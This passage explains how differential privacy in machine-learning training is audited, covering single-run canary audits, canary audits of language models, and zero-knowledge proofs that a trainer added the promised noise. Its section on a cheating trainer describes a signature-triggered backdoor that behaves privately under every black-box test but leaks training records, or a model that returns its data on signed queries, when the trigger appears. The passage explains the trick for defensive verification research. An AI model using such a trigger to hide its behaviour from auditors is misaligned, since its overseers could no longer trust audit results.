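Training thousands of copies is feasible for a digit classifier but not for a large language model. In 2023, Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed how to audit with a single training run. The auditor makes many canaries, tosses a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data, trains one model, and guesses which canaries were included. The auditor may skip canaries they are unsure about. If training satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most 73.1%.

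Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 canaries, guesses on the 100 clearest and gets 95 right. At ε = 1, at most about 73 of those guesses should be right. A 95% success rate implies an ε of at least ln(95/5), or about 2.9, before allowing for chance, and about 2 after.

Such audits take little computation but usually give weaker results. Annamalai and colleagues avoided them when testing shuffling because these audits do not measure DP-SGD tightly enough, even with powerful attackers. Better statistics can help. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) tested its method on a program that divided gradients by the batch size before clipping them, the same kind of mistake Tramèr and colleagues had found. The method caught the error at every claimed ε, while an earlier one missed it when the claimed ε was large.

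Auditing a language model also requires canaries that the model will memorize. In 2025, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues designed better canaries and measured an ε of about 1 for a language model fine-tuned with a proven ε of 4. Their attacker could not train other models for comparison or see the intermediate steps of training. Google tested whether VaultGemma recites its training text, but that test gave no lower bound on ε.

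Small changes to a training method can also change what an audit finds. Modi and colleagues tried ten ways of choosing which suspicious records their filter removes while training an image classifier. The measured ε ranged from 0 to 1.37, while accuracy stayed within one percentage point.

### A trainer that cheats

Audits assume that the program behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The programmer who alters the hospitals' training code can add a backdoor that breaks this assumption. Bell, Thudi and colleagues proved in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2026, first published in December 2025) that no black-box test can detect such a backdoor. In a black-box test, the auditor can submit any dataset and study the resulting models, but cannot see inside the program.

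The proof relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered program checks one part of the data for a message with a valid signature. If it finds one, it trains without privacy or outputs the records. Otherwise it runs standard DP-SGD. An auditor without the key cannot forge a signature, so every dataset the auditor tries produces a private model. Yet the program has no DP guarantee, because someone with the key can make it reveal the records. A trained model could be altered in the same way to return its training data whenever a query contains a valid signature.

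A programmer could also cheat by generating the noise from a secret number. The noise would look random to every auditor, but the programmer could recompute and subtract it. Both programmers are active attackers, and their changes can let an accomplice learn secrets just by reading or querying the result.

Reading the code would expose either trick, provided that the hospitals run the same code that the reviewers read. Trusted hardware can confirm this. Cryptographic proofs are an alternative that needs no special processor. The trainer first publishes commitments to the records and the weights, which hide the values but prevent the trainer from changing them later. The trainer then gives a zero-knowledge proof that it performed each step correctly, without revealing the records or the weights. The trainer and the verifier generate the noise together, so the trainer cannot choose it.

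These proofs take a lot of computation because the verifier has to check nearly all the work. Bell and colleagues report that an earlier system, by Shamsabadi and others, took about 100 hours to verify the DP-SGD training of a simple model at the scale of MNIST. Random lots cause much of the difficulty, because the verifier must check both that the trainer drew them at random and that every gradient belongs to the right lot.

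Their own method changes the training to make it easier to verify. It trains in stages, 16 for a dataset of 60,000 records. In each stage, the trainer finds weights that nearly minimise the error plus a penalty for moving far from the previous weights, then adds noise. The penalty limits how far one record can move the minimum. The verifier therefore needs to check only that the weights are close to the minimum and that the noise is right, not how the trainer found the weights. This takes one gradient per record, 60,000 in all, whereas the earlier system had to check more than 200,000.

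Verification took about three hours on a laptop, hundreds of times as long as training, which took less than 20 seconds on a graphics processor. A simulated internet connection between the two parties added about a quarter to the verification time. The version that Bell and colleagues built convinces only the verifier who takes part, although their design allows proofs that anyone can check.

The method covers only convex models such as logistic regression, whose error has no misleading local minima. The hospitals could use it if they trained only the last layer of an existing network on their 60,000 records. Their original plan, with 10,000 steps of 600 records, would require the verifier to check six million gradients. Bell and colleagues measured 0.1 seconds per gradient for a logistic regression with 512 inputs. At that rate the check would take about a week, and the gradients of a neural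 network take much longer to verify.

This kind of proof is most useful against a vendor who wants to skip the noise to make a model more accurate. Cebere and colleagues point out that it shows only that the program followed the algorithm as described, so it does not correct a mistake in the privacy theory. It also cannot stop the trainer from copying the patients' records and selling them.
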